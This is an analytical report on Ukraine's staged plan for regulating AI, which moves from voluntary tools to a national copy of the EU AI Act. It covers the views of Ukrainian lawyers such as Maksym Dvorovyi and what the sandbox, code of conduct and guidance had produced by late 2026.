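# Maksym Dvorovyi and Ukraine's bottom-up plan for regulating AI

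## What the 2023 roadmap and the 2024 white paper propose

Maksym Dvorovyi is a digital rights lawyer in Kyiv and senior legal counsel at Digital Security Lab Ukraine, a non-governmental organisation. He also belongs to the group negotiating the media and digital transformation part of Ukraine's entry into the European Union, according to International Media Support's speaker biography, *Maksym Dvorovyi*. That part of the talks covers AI law, and the Ukrainian government's plan for AI ends with a national version of an EU law, so he has reason to ask whether the plan would produce one.

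Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation (the Ministry) published its plan for regulating AI as a short roadmap in October 2023 and explained it at length in a thirty-page white paper in June 2024. Firms first get voluntary tools and no new legal duties. A binding law follows, modelled on the EU AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Ministry calls this sequence the bottom-up approach.

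### Why Ukraine has to adopt the EU AI Act

Ukraine applied for EU membership on 28 February 2022 and became a candidate on 23 June that year, according to h.ua's *Україна хоче відкрити всі переговорні кластери з ЄС до кінця 2026 року* (2026). A candidate must bring its law into line with EU law before it joins, a process called legal alignment. The talks cover 33 chapters in six clusters, according to Press Club Brussels Europe's *Enlargement*. Chapter 10, on digital transformation and media, is in the cluster on competitiveness and inclusive growth, and AI was among the subjects officials screened under it, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's digital drive moves EU accession forward*. Negotiations on that cluster opened on 13 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026). In March 2026, the European Commission gave Ukraine a set of conditions that included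 harmonising AI law with EU standards, according to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026).

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine had heard the same two years earlier. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024) describes a meeting in April 2024 at which EU officials explained what they expected of Ukraine and Moldova. They said Ukraine should write the Act into national law before it joins and have a supervisory body in place by then, rather than leave AI unregulated until accession, when the Act would apply directly. They also ruled out relying on the Council of Europe's AI convention as a substitute. They did not set dates for when each provision had to take effect, and the Ministry's timetable depends on the absence of those deadlines.

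The Act itself, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the risk that their use poses to people. It has four tiers:

- **Banned uses**, such as social scoring.
- **High-risk systems**, which firms may sell only if they meet a long set of duties. An annex to the Act lists eight sensitive areas, employment, education and law enforcement among them, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products counts too.
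- **Systems with transparency duties.** A chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine, for instance.
- **Everything else**, such as spam filters, which carries almost no new duties.

Separate rules cover the general-purpose models on which many products run.

Ukraine has committed to copying the EU AI Act, whose deadlines are still changing. In June 2026 the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside products to 2 August 2028 (CADE, *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*). The amendment did not change the substance of the high-risk duties, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, and the transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026.

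### Two documents with no legal force

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's roadmap, *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні*, is a set of slides that came from the work of the Ministry's expert committee on AI. It has five aims: to keep Ukrainian firms competitive and help them enter global markets, to build Ukraine's brand as a digital nation, to protect human rights, to create a culture of self-regulation and co-regulation, and to join the European market on EU standards. (In self-regulation, firms set and enforce their own rules; in co-regulation, an industry body does this with state recognition and oversight.) The white paper has three aims, which the Ministry considers equally important: competitiveness, human rights and European integration. Building a national brand is no longer listed as an aim, and self-regulation is now a means of achieving the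 aims.

At the front of the white paper, the Ministry describes it as analytical material, not a public policy document in the sense of Ukraine's Law on Law-Making Activity. The Ukrainian original, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Біла книга з регулювання ШІ в Україні* (2024), has the same disclaimer. The white paper is a consultation version, open to comment for three months, and the Ministry promised a final version that the state and business could treat as an agreed guide. A later slide deck among the Ukrainian Bar Association's materials, *UkrAIne*, nevertheless calls the white paper a "public policy document". The disclaimer matters to a firm that plans around the white paper's dates, because the firm could not hold the Ministry to them.

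In both documents, stage one, the period without a binding AI law, lasts two to three years. It ends between October 2025 and October 2026 if counted from October 2023, but could last until June 2027 if counted from the white paper. The roadmap's slides spread the tasks of stage one over 2023 to 2025. A later version, *Regulation*, on the website of the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, gives each task a start and an end and runs to 2026.

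| Task | Planned years |
|---|---|
| General recommendations | 2023–2024 |
| Recommendations for particular sectors | 2024–2026 |
| Part in the pilot of HUDERIA, a human rights assessment | 2023–2024 |
| Adaptation of HUDERIA for Ukraine | 2024–2026 |
| Preparation of a regulatory sandbox | 2023–2025 |
| Launch of the sandbox | 2025–2026 |
| Voluntary codes of conduct and AI labelling | 2023–2026 |
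| Draft of the white paper | 2023–2024 |
| Consultation on the white paper and publication | 2024–2025 |
| Ukrainian law modelled on the EU AI Act | 2023–2026 |

The plan in the last row, to draft a law, has changed more than those in the other rows. In both documents the Ministry proposed to start drafting as soon as the EU had adopted its own law, in 2024. Both also chart a possible timeline, ending in 2027, in which Ukrainian drafts incorporate the EU AI Act in portions marked 20 and 50 per cent. By December 2024 the Ministry planned to begin drafting only in 2027, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation is not in hurry*. In October 2025, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *AI regulation* (2025) gave 2027 as the date for a culture of self-regulation and 2030 for EU standards in legislation. The Ministry attributed this schedule to the white paper,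 whose own chart stops at 2027. In June 2026 it brought the drafting forward to that year, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*.

### How each voluntary tool should work

Much of stage one depends on the impact assessment. The roadmap names HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing what an AI system could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In the white paper, the Ministry is less specific, saying it will adapt a methodology from the best foreign models. A firm answers questions about its product and gets a grade of low, medium or high impact on human rights. It can do this alone or with help from the state, and public bodies can grade their own systems too. The EU AI Act puts a system in its high-risk tier mainly because the system's use appears on a list, so the three grades do not correspond to the Act's tiers.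 A firm with a "medium" grade would still have to check the list.

The grade is one factor in admission to the regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which firms develop or test a product and get advice on legal compliance. The Ministry runs the sandbox for AI, blockchain and some other new technologies. Because places are limited, it intends to favour products with a medium or high impact and products of social significance, with some preference for startups and small firms. Experts check each product against all future requirements, using the EU AI Act as the benchmark. Firms get no exemption from existing law. The Ministry also aims to give officials practice with real products, because some of those officials may later have to supervise the market.

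The Ministry plans a legal advice platform for firms outside the sandbox. A firm completes the impact assessment and receives recommendations based on the result. Its own lawyers or compliance officers then carry them out, or a law firm does so free of charge. The white paper has no estimate of how many law firms would volunteer.

Labelling is the lightest of the tools. A developer fills in a web form about its system: the training data, the algorithms, the range of decisions the system can produce, privacy safeguards, human monitoring, how users can interpret the results, and steps against bias. The form generates a visual label and a piece of code for the firm's website, which let anyone open the disclosure. The Ministry compares this to the ingredients list on food. The comparison is generous because the developer, unlike a food producer, decides how much to disclose. The Ministry says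 plainly that the label does not certify anything.

Recommendations are guidance documents that the Ministry writes with other state bodies and non-governmental organisations. Some are general and address problems common to most AI systems. Others cover a single sector, such as journalism, health care or policing; guidance for the media came first. Firms can use the recommendations to decide what to do before the law arrives, but have no legal obligation to follow them. The Ministry expects many of the sector documents to stay in use after stage one, because a general law will leave a lot of detail open.

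Firms would take on slightly more under a voluntary code of conduct, a published set of commitments on responsible AI that they choose to sign. The Ministry offers to draft one if the industry requests it. The sanction for breaking the code is a loss of reputation, which works only if somebody checks compliance. The white paper does not settle how to do this. The Ministry mentions periodic voluntary reports and quarterly meetings of the signatories, and asks readers for better ideas.

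All of these tools would sit on one website, the Responsible AI Centre. Ukrainian organisations would also act as "trusted flaggers" for the large foreign platforms, a role borrowed from the EU's Digital Services Act. They would screen users' complaints about AI and human rights and pass the valid ones to the platform, which would give them priority. The Ministry had preliminary agreements with two organisations, including Dvorovyi's employer, Digital Security Lab. The Ministry estimated that agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google could cover about 84 per cent of possible human rights violations. That figure is the four companies' share of the world market for generative AI models and platforms in 2023. Market share is a poor measure of harm because, for example, a bank's credit-scoring system can treat people unfairly without any of the four being involved.

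### What has to exist before stage two

Under the roadmap, the Ministry would move to a law only when firms had received the tools to prepare and existing protections for citizens were no longer enough. It also expected the start of stage two to coincide with formal demands from the EU. The white paper adds that nothing in the Ukrainian law may contradict the EU AI Act. The drafters may not fill gaps with provisions from other countries' laws, since Ukraine would have to remove them later, but they may bring the EU provisions into force in steps.

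A supervisory body is harder to create. In the roadmap's slides, stage one gives the state time to set one up, among other things. In the white paper, the Ministry plans only to build up the skills of a future regulator in stage one, and the law's phased start in stage two leaves time to set up the body. The only firm deadline is EU accession, which has no date.

In June 2025 Fedorov, the minister who presented both documents, said that Ukraine would find it difficult to regulate AI as the EU does because it lacked a developed AI market that required strict rules, according to NV's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025). His statement is hard to reconcile with the white paper, whose second stage is to implement the EU AI Act.

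### The Ministry's case for voluntary tools first

Writing for foreign readers in the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*, Mykhailo Fedorov argued that rapid regulation of a fast-moving field is always risky, so the state should begin by helping firms check their own systems, with "no mandatory requirements or penalties" in the first phase. He presented regulation as inevitable and the first phase as preparation for it. The deputy minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, similarly warned when the white paper came out that drastic moves could slow the sector down, as quoted in the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024).

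The white paper contains a fuller argument, which begins with how little experience legislators can draw on when regulating AI. Laws on online trade could build on centuries of ordinary trade, and data protection law could build on experience with paper files. Modern AI had no such offline predecessor, so a country with few resources does better to wait and learn from other countries' mistakes.

The Ministry's next point, about money and staff, is stronger. The Ministry argues that a ban citizens can enforce only through the courts is too slow for digital harms, which recur while a case is pending. An AI law therefore needs a regulator that can order a firm to stop. Britain planned to spend £10 million just to strengthen its existing regulators for AI, and Ukraine could not find even a proportionate sum during the war. Without a regulator, the state could not trace or fine most offenders,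 so the law would not protect people in practice.

This is a good argument against passing the full Act in 2024. It also points to a weakness in stage one, when citizens have no AI regulator and must rely on the courts and the older laws that the Ministry has just described as inadequate. The Ministry partly concedes this when it writes that it currently has no better tool than its recommendations. Only 14 per cent of respondents opposed a law in a Kantar Ukraine survey quoted in the white paper, while 45 per cent wanted one and 41 per cent were undecided.

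The Ministry also cites a study of 219 AI companies, of which 125 (57 per cent) had their headquarters abroad and 94 in Ukraine. Thirty-four of the companies built parts of AI products with or for others. The Ministry concludes that the industry is focused on foreign markets and will have to meet EU rules whatever Ukraine does. It invokes the "Brussels effect", the tendency of international firms to apply EU standards everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. Where a company has its headquarters is weak evidence of where it sells. But if the Ministry is right, exporters would gain little from the delay, since the EU AI Act binds them anyway. The delay would instead benefit firms that sell only in Ukraine, and leave Ukrainians without the Act's protection in the meantime.

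### An invented example: software that ranks job applicants

A hypothetical twelve-person company in Kyiv makes software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers. Hiring is a useful test case because the Ministry names automated hiring decisions among the cases where a biased system can do serious damage.

In stage one the firm may sell its product without approval. It must obey existing laws, above all the personal data law, which gives people a right to protection from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them. Everything else is voluntary. The firm can take the impact assessment, which would probably give it a medium or high grade, and use that grade to apply for the sandbox, where its small size counts in its favour. If it is admitted, experts might find that the software puts mothers at a disadvantage by marking down applicants with career gaps, but the firm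 would be free to ignore that finding. If it is not admitted, it can use the legal advice platform. It can also sign a code and publish a label that is detailed about privacy but vague about bias. It faces no penalty if it does none of this. A job applicant whom the software ranked last would have no AI regulator to complain to, and the trusted flagger scheme would not help because it covers only large platforms.

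Stage two would make most of these choices for the firm. The EU AI Act treats AI in employment decisions as high-risk, so under a faithful Ukrainian copy the firm would have to:

- run a risk management process for as long as the product is on sale;
- examine its training data for bias;
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- give employers instructions that let them understand and override the ranking;
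- complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, before the first sale.

Employers would also have duties. The system may not make the final hiring decision without a qualified human, according to The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026). The June amendment has since superseded the article's start date of August 2026. If the firm added a feature that scored candidates' emotions in video interviews, it would fall into the banned tier.

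The date when these obligations would bind the firm depends on where its customers are. If it sells to an employer in Warsaw, the EU's high-risk rules apply to it from 2 December 2027, regardless of what the Ukrainian parliament has done by then. If it sells only in Ukraine, it would not be bound until the Ukrainian law takes effect, and perhaps later, because the Ministry wants to be able to postpone the obligations that affect the most systems.

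## What Dvorovyi and other Ukrainian lawyers say about the plan

Dvorovyi writes about media and online platforms, and does not appear to have published any view on the roadmap, the white paper or the merits of the EU AI Act. His work is still relevant because, much like the Ministry, he works on fitting an EU digital law into the legal system of a country that is outside the EU and at war. Other Ukrainian lawyers who have assessed the AI plan mostly accept its voluntary tools but disagree about how much binding law Ukraine needs alongside them.

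### Dvorovyi's work on platform law

Dvorovyi has worked on media law reform since 2015 and helped draft Ukraine's Law on Media, according to Tech Policy Press's *Maksym Dvorovyi*. His doctoral research at Kyiv-Mohyla Academy is on the Brussels effect in platform regulation, which the Ministry also invokes for AI. He is also helping draft the law that will bring the EU's Digital Services Act into Ukraine, according to International Media Support (IMS). The 2022 act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, handle disputes with users and be open about how they recommend content. His other work includes legal support for the Commission on Journalism Ethics, through which Ukrainian media regulate themselves, though this doesn't show what he thinks of self-regulation by AI firms.

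His fullest recent argument is in Dvorovyi (2026), *Захист прав користувачів цифрових платформ державою*, an article on the rights of platform users. The government has committed to a law aligned with the Digital Services Act by the end of 2026. Dvorovyi considers this timetable quick and argues that Ukraine cannot simply copy the act, because its enforcement depends on two arrangements that Ukraine cannot use without being an EU member. A platform based outside the EU has to appoint a legal representative in one member state, whose regulator then supervises it for the whole Union, and the European Commission itself enforces the rules against the largest platforms.

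One option is to give a Ukrainian regulator the Commission's role. Dvorovyi thinks platforms might ignore the regulator, which would leave blocking as the state's only sanction. Blocking would cut users off from information and from their own archives and messages, so a law meant to protect their rights could restrict those rights further. In February 2025 Dvorovyi and Banisar wrote a Council of Europe legal opinion on a similar proposal, a Ukrainian bill about information security.

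He points out that in wartime the state can use martial law to place extra limits on human rights, while the regulators for broadcasting and for electronic communications lack the money and staff for their existing work. New powers could make them worse at regulating, even if those powers covered only platforms based in Ukraine. He also thinks that public debate about platform regulation in Ukraine barely exists, or rests on a simplified idea of how platforms work.

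He comes closest to discussing self-regulation when he describes the thinking behind the Digital Services Act, which is that users should need a regulator only when a platform fails to protect their rights or give them an informed choice. But platforms already have binding duties under the Act, so this passage is not evidence that he supports voluntary codes.

The shortage of money and staff clearly applies to AI too, since the Ministry makes the same point about an AI regulator. The problem of jurisdiction applies only in part. Under the EU AI Act, national authorities supervise most high-risk systems sold in their own markets, so under similar rules a Ukrainian regulator could act against a Kyiv company that sells software for ranking job applicants. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and a Ukrainian copy of those rules would run into the difficulty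 that Dvorovyi describes for platforms. He does not make this comparison himself.

Two joint publications also carry his name, though it is harder to tell which of their views are his. He belongs to a group of experts on platform regulation that IMS coordinates. The group's first set of advice, IMS's *Recommendations for Moldovan and Ukrainian legislators and regulators for mitigating systemic risk* (2025), has a disclaimer that members do not necessarily agree on every point. The experts want a regulator's independence safeguarded before a candidate country passes any law like the Digital Services Act. They also doubt that every provision of the act would suit every country outside the EU, and call for particular care in drafting such a law in Ukraine because of the war.

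The second is *Operational Readiness for DSA Alignment*, a checklist for candidate countries by Rud, Burdiak and thirteen colleagues (2026). It followed a workshop in March 2026 at which the European Commission told candidates that they should concentrate on being ready to apply the Digital Services Act and did not have to reproduce it in full before joining. On AI, EU officials had gone further and asked Ukraine for a national version of the AI Act before accession.

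Some items on the checklist, such as guidance for businesses and a tool for assessing their own readiness, resemble parts of the Ministry's voluntary stage. But the Ministry leaves its AI regulator to stage two, whereas Rud and colleagues begin with the choice of a regulator because they think none of the other preparations can work without one. They had platforms in mind, though, and mention the EU AI Act only as one of the laws with which a platform bill must be compatible. The Ministry could also reply that a platform regulator has work to do before accession, such as certifying the organisations that will flag illegal content, while an AI regulator would have no AI law to enforce. An AI regulator could still run the sandbox and train its staff, but the Ministry already plans to do both.

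### Parliament's researchers want a basic law

The Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, examined the white paper in a briefing, *Інформаційна довідка щодо тенденцій правового регулювання технологій штучного інтелекту в Україні та Індії*, which compares Ukraine with India. The briefing's views are not parliament's official position. It cites an analysis of the white paper by Boiko and Horodyskyi to describe the two stages, but does not report what they thought of the plan.

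The Research Service calls the white paper timely and necessary, but objects that it is only an analytical document with the Ministry's own vision, which the Ministry had already stated on the first page. It also compares the paper unfavourably with the European Commission's white paper on AI, which drew more than 1,200 responses to an online questionnaire. The researchers treat these responses as part of the work of writing the EU paper, but the Commission collected them after publishing it in February 2020, as the Ministry also set out to do. A fair comparison would need the number of responses the Ministry received, which the Research Service does not give. The Research Service makes a better comparison when it notes that the Commission published a data strategy alongside its paper and the Ministry did not.

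The researchers' main recommendation is a basic law on AI. It would set out the principles that human welfare comes before other goals, that people stay in control of AI systems, and that no system may covertly manipulate behaviour or be able to set out on its own to harm people. The researchers would also like a national strategy with short-term and long-term goals, but they note that the EU didn't require one before legislating, so Ukraine need not wait for it.

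A short law of this kind would be quicker to write than a national version of the EU AI Act, but it would do less. The Act affects firms through specific duties, such as keeping logs and testing data for bias, which an inspector can check. An inspector could do little to enforce a duty to put human welfare first. The Ministry's objection about money also applies here, because the researchers call for effective control over AI without explaining who would exercise it or what it would cost.

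India is an odd model for this recommendation. Its telecommunications regulator concluded in July 2023 that the country urgently needed a framework for all sectors and an independent AI authority, which supports passing a general law more than waiting. India has no general AI law and relies on guidance and rules for particular sectors. Its securities regulator, for instance, has required reports on the use of AI in financial markets since 2019. The Research Service admires this softer approach and suggests that Ukraine could borrow from it in health care, finance and communications.

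The Research Service makes a stronger case about older laws. Ukraine's personal data law is based on a 1995 EU directive that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's current privacy law, has replaced. The researchers want parliament to update the Ukrainian law while it works on AI. The Ministry's argument for patience is weak here, because it named data protection as a field where legislators did have experience.

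### Whether firms have enough reason to volunteer

Olha Petriv, an AI lawyer at the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation, has pointed to a problem with the plan's voluntary stage. In a speech on disinformation at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Norway in June 2025, she spoke of "weak incentives for voluntary self-regulation", in the words of the Council of Europe's *Ukrainian AI Legal Expert Warns of Growing Disinformation Threat*. She also listed poor digital literacy and the lack of oversight of foreign platforms. She called Ukraine's self-regulation initiative a crucial step, but said it would not be enough unless the country also taught children to question what they see online.

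Petriv is also close to the scheme. She sits on the Ministry's AI committee, and CEDEM is the secretariat of the self-regulatory organisation that fourteen technology companies founded that June. CEDEM and the IT Ukraine Association, an industry body, monitor the members' compliance, according to Mezha's *Ethical implementation of AI*. Her doubt about incentives carries more weight because she has good reason to want the initiative to succeed.

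The companies answer that trust is good for business. The founder of the voice AI company EVE.calls described membership to Mezha as an investment in the trust of the EU and international partners. MacPaw, a software company, expected membership to help firms prepare for European regulation and a Ukrainian AI law. These motives are believable for companies with customers abroad, but they give little reason to think that a firm selling only in Ukraine would join. All the companies that Mezha quotes in defence of the scheme had already joined it. Membership is open only to companies that meet the criteria in the scheme's founding memorandum, according to the IT Ukraine Association's *ITU joins the secretariat of Ukraine's first self-regulatory organisation*, so the firms with the worst practices are the least likely to be members.

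Oleksandr Krakovetsky, a technology executive rather than a lawyer, was harsher. He told Mezha that the memorandum has no legal force and mainly serves to draw attention to the subject. Some provisions, such as those on privacy, repeat what the law already requires. Others, in his view, are so demanding that following them all would make any real project too slow and expensive. If he is right, members have a motive to sign and then comply selectively. He would prefer specific standards, with independent certification for systems that affect people's lives and safety. The EU AI Act treats high-risk systems similarly, although Krakovetsky also worries that a Ukrainian law would be too crude.

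In *International Approaches to AI Development and Principles of Responsibility for Use* (2025), Petriv and a CEDEM colleague, Spesyvtseva, argue that binding rules should accompany the voluntary tools. They see guidance documents as useful for building good habits, but think the state's main task is to set these rules, above all on who is responsible when an AI system makes or carries out a decision. They want the rules to separate the obligations of developers, providers, users and the state.

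One of their reasons is the Council of Europe's AI convention, which requires states to hold someone accountable when AI harms human rights. They write that Ukraine joined it in 2025 and must therefore develop a legal framework. This slightly overstates the obligation. Ukraine signed the convention that May, as Bilyk (2025) reports in *Ukraine Signs AI Convention*, but a state takes on a treaty's full duties only when it ratifies it.

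Petriv and Spesyvtseva recommend a mixture of voluntary standards, laws aimed at particular problems and coordination between state bodies, rather than adopting the whole EU AI Act at once. One proposal is to amend the Electoral Code so that political campaigns must disclose their use of AI or deepfakes. Another is to translate a risk management framework published by NIST, the American standards institute, and adopt it as a voluntary national standard. State bodies could then require it when they buy AI systems.

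The procurement idea is the best answer to Petriv's own complaint about incentives. A company could still ignore the standard, but it would lose the state as a customer. The state would check compliance as the buyer, so it would not need a new regulator. The bodies that already supervise campaigns could likewise enforce the electoral rule. Liability rules would be harder to enforce without a regulator, because people would have to go to court, and the Ministry considers courts too slow for digital harms.

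### The lawyers who call the plan pragmatic

Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026), two lawyers at the Kyiv commercial law firm Avellum, give the most favourable assessment. In *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, they call the bottom-up approach pragmatic because the technology is changing fast, Ukraine is under unusual constraints and the EU AI Act was itself uncertain. The article mainly describes the white paper for foreign lawyers and does not discuss how the delay might harm the people whom AI systems assess.

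Their point about uncertainty was reasonable when they published it in March 2026, although its footnote cites a different EU package, on sustainability rules. The point is weaker now because the June amendment settled the Act's dates, so Ukrainian drafters know what they have to copy. The Ministry has brought the drafting forward, but according to Sud.ua's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030*, it still defends its phased approach.

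Kozhukhar and Petrenko also point out that existing laws still apply to firms in stage one. This is the best available answer to the criticism that the plan leaves people unprotected, but one of those laws is the personal data law that the Research Service wants parliament to update. Oleksiy Skrypka, the founder of EVE.calls, a company in the self-regulation scheme, told Mezha that technology often outpaces the law, so people can suffer harm even when no one has formally broken a rule. His examples were ride prices that rise for customers who seem able to pay, loan refusals based on the type of phone a person uses, and software that rejects CVs because it has learned an employer's old prejudices.

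## What the voluntary stage had produced by late 2026

Skrypka's company is one of 14 that signed the voluntary code of conduct, dated 16 December 2024. In June 2026, as drafting of the AI law began, the Ministry listed the results of stage one, which dev.ua reported as 14 companies in the self-regulation scheme, 11 sets of recommendations, 90 applications to the sandbox and 15 audited products. The table compares the original plan with these results and with later deadlines from a draft government plan.

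| Tool | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | 2023–2026 | 14 signatories in December 2024; a self-regulatory organisation in June 2025 |
| Sandbox | Launch in 2025–2026 | Launch in June 2025; 15 companies finished by June 2026 |
| Recommendations | 2023–2026 | 11 documents by June 2026, and more since |
| HUDERIA | Pilot by 2024, Ukrainian version by 2026 | Workshops, and assessments in the sandbox; online self-assessment due in December 2027 |
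| Labels, legal advice platform, trusted flaggers | During stage one | Absent from the Ministry's June 2026 list |

### Fourteen companies and the people who check them

Ukraine has more than 240 AI companies, according to European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026), so the signatories make up at most about 6 per cent of the industry. They include some of its best-known companies, such as Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe and the ride-hailing service Uklon. The same companies that signed the code later founded the self-regulatory organisation, except that Yieldy replaced BlueBird.

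The *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Ethical and Responsible Use* (2024), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, has eight principles, which range from risk management and privacy to human oversight and intellectual property. Each principle has a list of measures that compliance "may include", and companies choose among them. Among other commitments, signatories must let a human review and correct the system's decisions, and let users challenge those with serious consequences. But the code defines a user as someone who interacts with the system, so if an employer uploads CVs to ranking software, the applicants may not count as users.

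Compliance is very easy in the first phase. A company passes if it takes at least one action that applies the principles during the reporting period and describes it in its report. Under a literal reading, one staff training session on cybersecurity would be enough. The low bar may help get companies into the habit of reporting, but it also makes a clean first-year record weak evidence of how a company's products affect people.

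The memorandum that founded the organisation, published by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine (2025), is stricter on procedure. Companies must report on the previous year by 31 January, so the first reports were due in January 2026. A secretariat from CEDEM and the IT Ukraine Association reviews the reports. It can warn a company or demand corrections, and the organisation may carry out audits. The heaviest penalty is exclusion, which the member companies decide by simple majority.

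Both organisations in the secretariat have ties to the code or the industry. CEDEM helped initiate the code and celebrates the organisation's launch in its annual report (CEDEM, 2026), while the IT Ukraine Association represents the industry. They may still be strict, but their verdicts would be easier to trust if they published them. Under the code, companies share their reports with one another and must publish only some yearly material, such as a blog post. No full report appears to be public, and the Ministry's June list has no figures for reports received, warnings or exclusions.

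### What the sandbox gave its participants

The sandbox started on the schedule published by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, although the Cabinet resolution behind it had taken effect in autumn 2024. The Ministry spent the months in between building an application system and recruiting experts, according to its *One year after the adoption of the Sandbox resolution* (2025). By mid-November 2025 it had received more than 30 applications, and two companies had finished. The government then relaxed the entry rules by admitting sole proprietors, dropping the request for certificates about bankruptcy and tax debts, and adding energy and culture to the eligible fields, as the Ministry's *Sandbox is becoming more accessible for developers and startups* (2025) explains.

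Fifteen companies had completed testing by June 2026. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *One year of the AI and blockchain Sandbox* (2026) gives the number of applications as "more than 80", slightly below the figure in dev.ua. By either count, roughly one applicant in six had completed testing. The fifteen came from fields including government technology, health care, culture and defence. The sandbox also accepts blockchain products, so fewer than fifteen of the companies may have tested AI systems.

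Participants receive a free legal, technical and business audit. The lawyers can check a product against the EU AI Act, review its handling of personal data and use HUDERIA to assess its effect on human rights. The Ministry chooses a team of experts to suit each company's needs, so not every company will have had every check. The experts come from the private sector, which probably improves the advice but does less to give future supervisors practice with real products, one of the white paper's aims. Participants can also talk to the state bodies responsible for their sector, and some officials will have learned from that.

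Artellence, which analyses data from open sources and has developed its own facial recognition system, was the first company to complete testing in the sandbox, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *The first company successfully completed testing within the Sandbox* (2025). The white paper called for sensitive products of this kind to be tested there. The EU AI Act bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, so it matters where the system's images come from, but the announcement doesn't cover this or what the experts made of it. The experts sign non-disclosure agreements, and the Ministry reports that their advice has led to "concrete improvements" in participants' products but gives no example. It could protect trade secrets and still publish an anonymous summary of the faults the experts found most often.

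The Ministry of Digital Transformation promised the Cabinet a full report on the experiment, with proposals for legislation, by the end of 2026. Its draft *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028* also sets a target of 200 tested projects by June 2028. If the first fifteen count towards that target, the sandbox would have to test about 90 a year, six times as many as in its first year.

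### Plenty of guidance, and a late HUDERIA

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine has delivered recommendations more fully than any other tool. After the media guidance, it presented recommendations on human rights in February 2024 and on universities in April 2025, and guidance on AI agents followed in April 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the guidance on agents advises organisations to judge a system by its autonomy, from tools that help draft text to agents that act across several systems by themselves. The Ministry has also issued limits on the use of AI in science, which rule out crediting AI as a co-author. The guidance on agents suggests that voluntary documents can keep up with the technology better than a statute could. It is not known how many organisations follow any of these documents.

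HUDERIA is further behind. The Ministry has held workshops on the method, and the sandbox experts use it, but the Ministry does not report how many of the fifteen companies went through a HUDERIA assessment. Companies still lack an assessment that any developer can complete alone, which the white paper made the starting point for the other tools. The draft operational plan schedules this for December 2027. That is after the end of stage one on any reading of the two documents, and it is the month in which the EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin to apply. The hypothetical Kyiv company with the CV software could have applied to the sandbox in 2025, but if it had been turned away, it would have had no official online version of the assessment to use instead.

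### No one has measured whether the tools work

All these figures measure activity. They show that the Ministry can run a programme during a war and that some companies want free advice. They can't show that a company changed a product because of the code, or that fewer people suffered unfair decisions. Evidence of those effects could include error rates for different groups of applicants before and after an audit, or complaints against signatories compared with complaints against similar companies outside the scheme.

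Nobody appears to have published such a study. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reviews Ukraine, but it covers AI in government and stops at June 2025, when the sandbox and the self-regulatory organisation began. PMCG's *Advancing AI Readiness for Resilient Growth in Ukraine* describes an assessment of the country's readiness for AI that was presented in Kyiv in April 2026. The assessment lists the need for a comprehensive regulatory framework among the critical gaps, but that gap concerns missing law, which the plan always left until later.

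The gap in the evidence may remain over the next few years, because the Ministry could meet the targets in the draft operational plan without learning whether the tools protect anyone. The plan measures HUDERIA's success by whether the self-assessment section exists on the Ministry's website, and the sandbox's success by the number of projects tested.

### From a signed convention to a draft law

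In May 2025, while its voluntary tools were starting up, Ukraine signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, subject to ratification. The convention's duties mainly concern public bodies. States may choose how to deal with private companies, but they must address the risks those companies create. Odessa Journal slightly understates this requirement when it stresses that companies would apply the convention's principles voluntarily.

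In July 2025 the Ministry of Digital Transformation began a partnership with the EU4Digital programme, funded by the European Commission, to prepare for the EU AI Act. The first workshops, in October, drew more than 150 people from ministries, parliament, business, universities and civil society, according to the Ministry. At the end of that month the Ministry announced that Ukraine had joined the European AI Board, where EU member states coordinate how they apply the Act. As a non-member, Ukraine attends as an observer without a vote, but it can learn how national authorities interpret the rules it will have to adopt.

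At that point the Ministry still expected legislation only by 2030, but EU accession then sped up the process. A month after the Commission set its conditions in March 2026, Ukraine approved a national programme for adapting its law to EU law, which calls for a separate law on AI, according to SUD.UA. In June a working group of more than 100 people, including members of parliament, officials and Ukrainian and foreign experts, held its first meeting. They discussed the bill's concept and structure and the preparation of a regulator, and the Ministry said the group would write the law during 2026.

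The draft operational plan requires the AI bill to reach the Cabinet by December 2026. The Cabinet must then approve it and parliament must pass it, so Ukraine will not have an AI law at the end of the year even if it keeps to that schedule. A second bill, due at the Cabinet by June 2027, would create a Unified Digital Regulator and make it responsible for supervising the AI market. These dates could still move, because a later version of the plan, *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026), merges some of the measures and leaves the date and number of the Cabinet's order blank.

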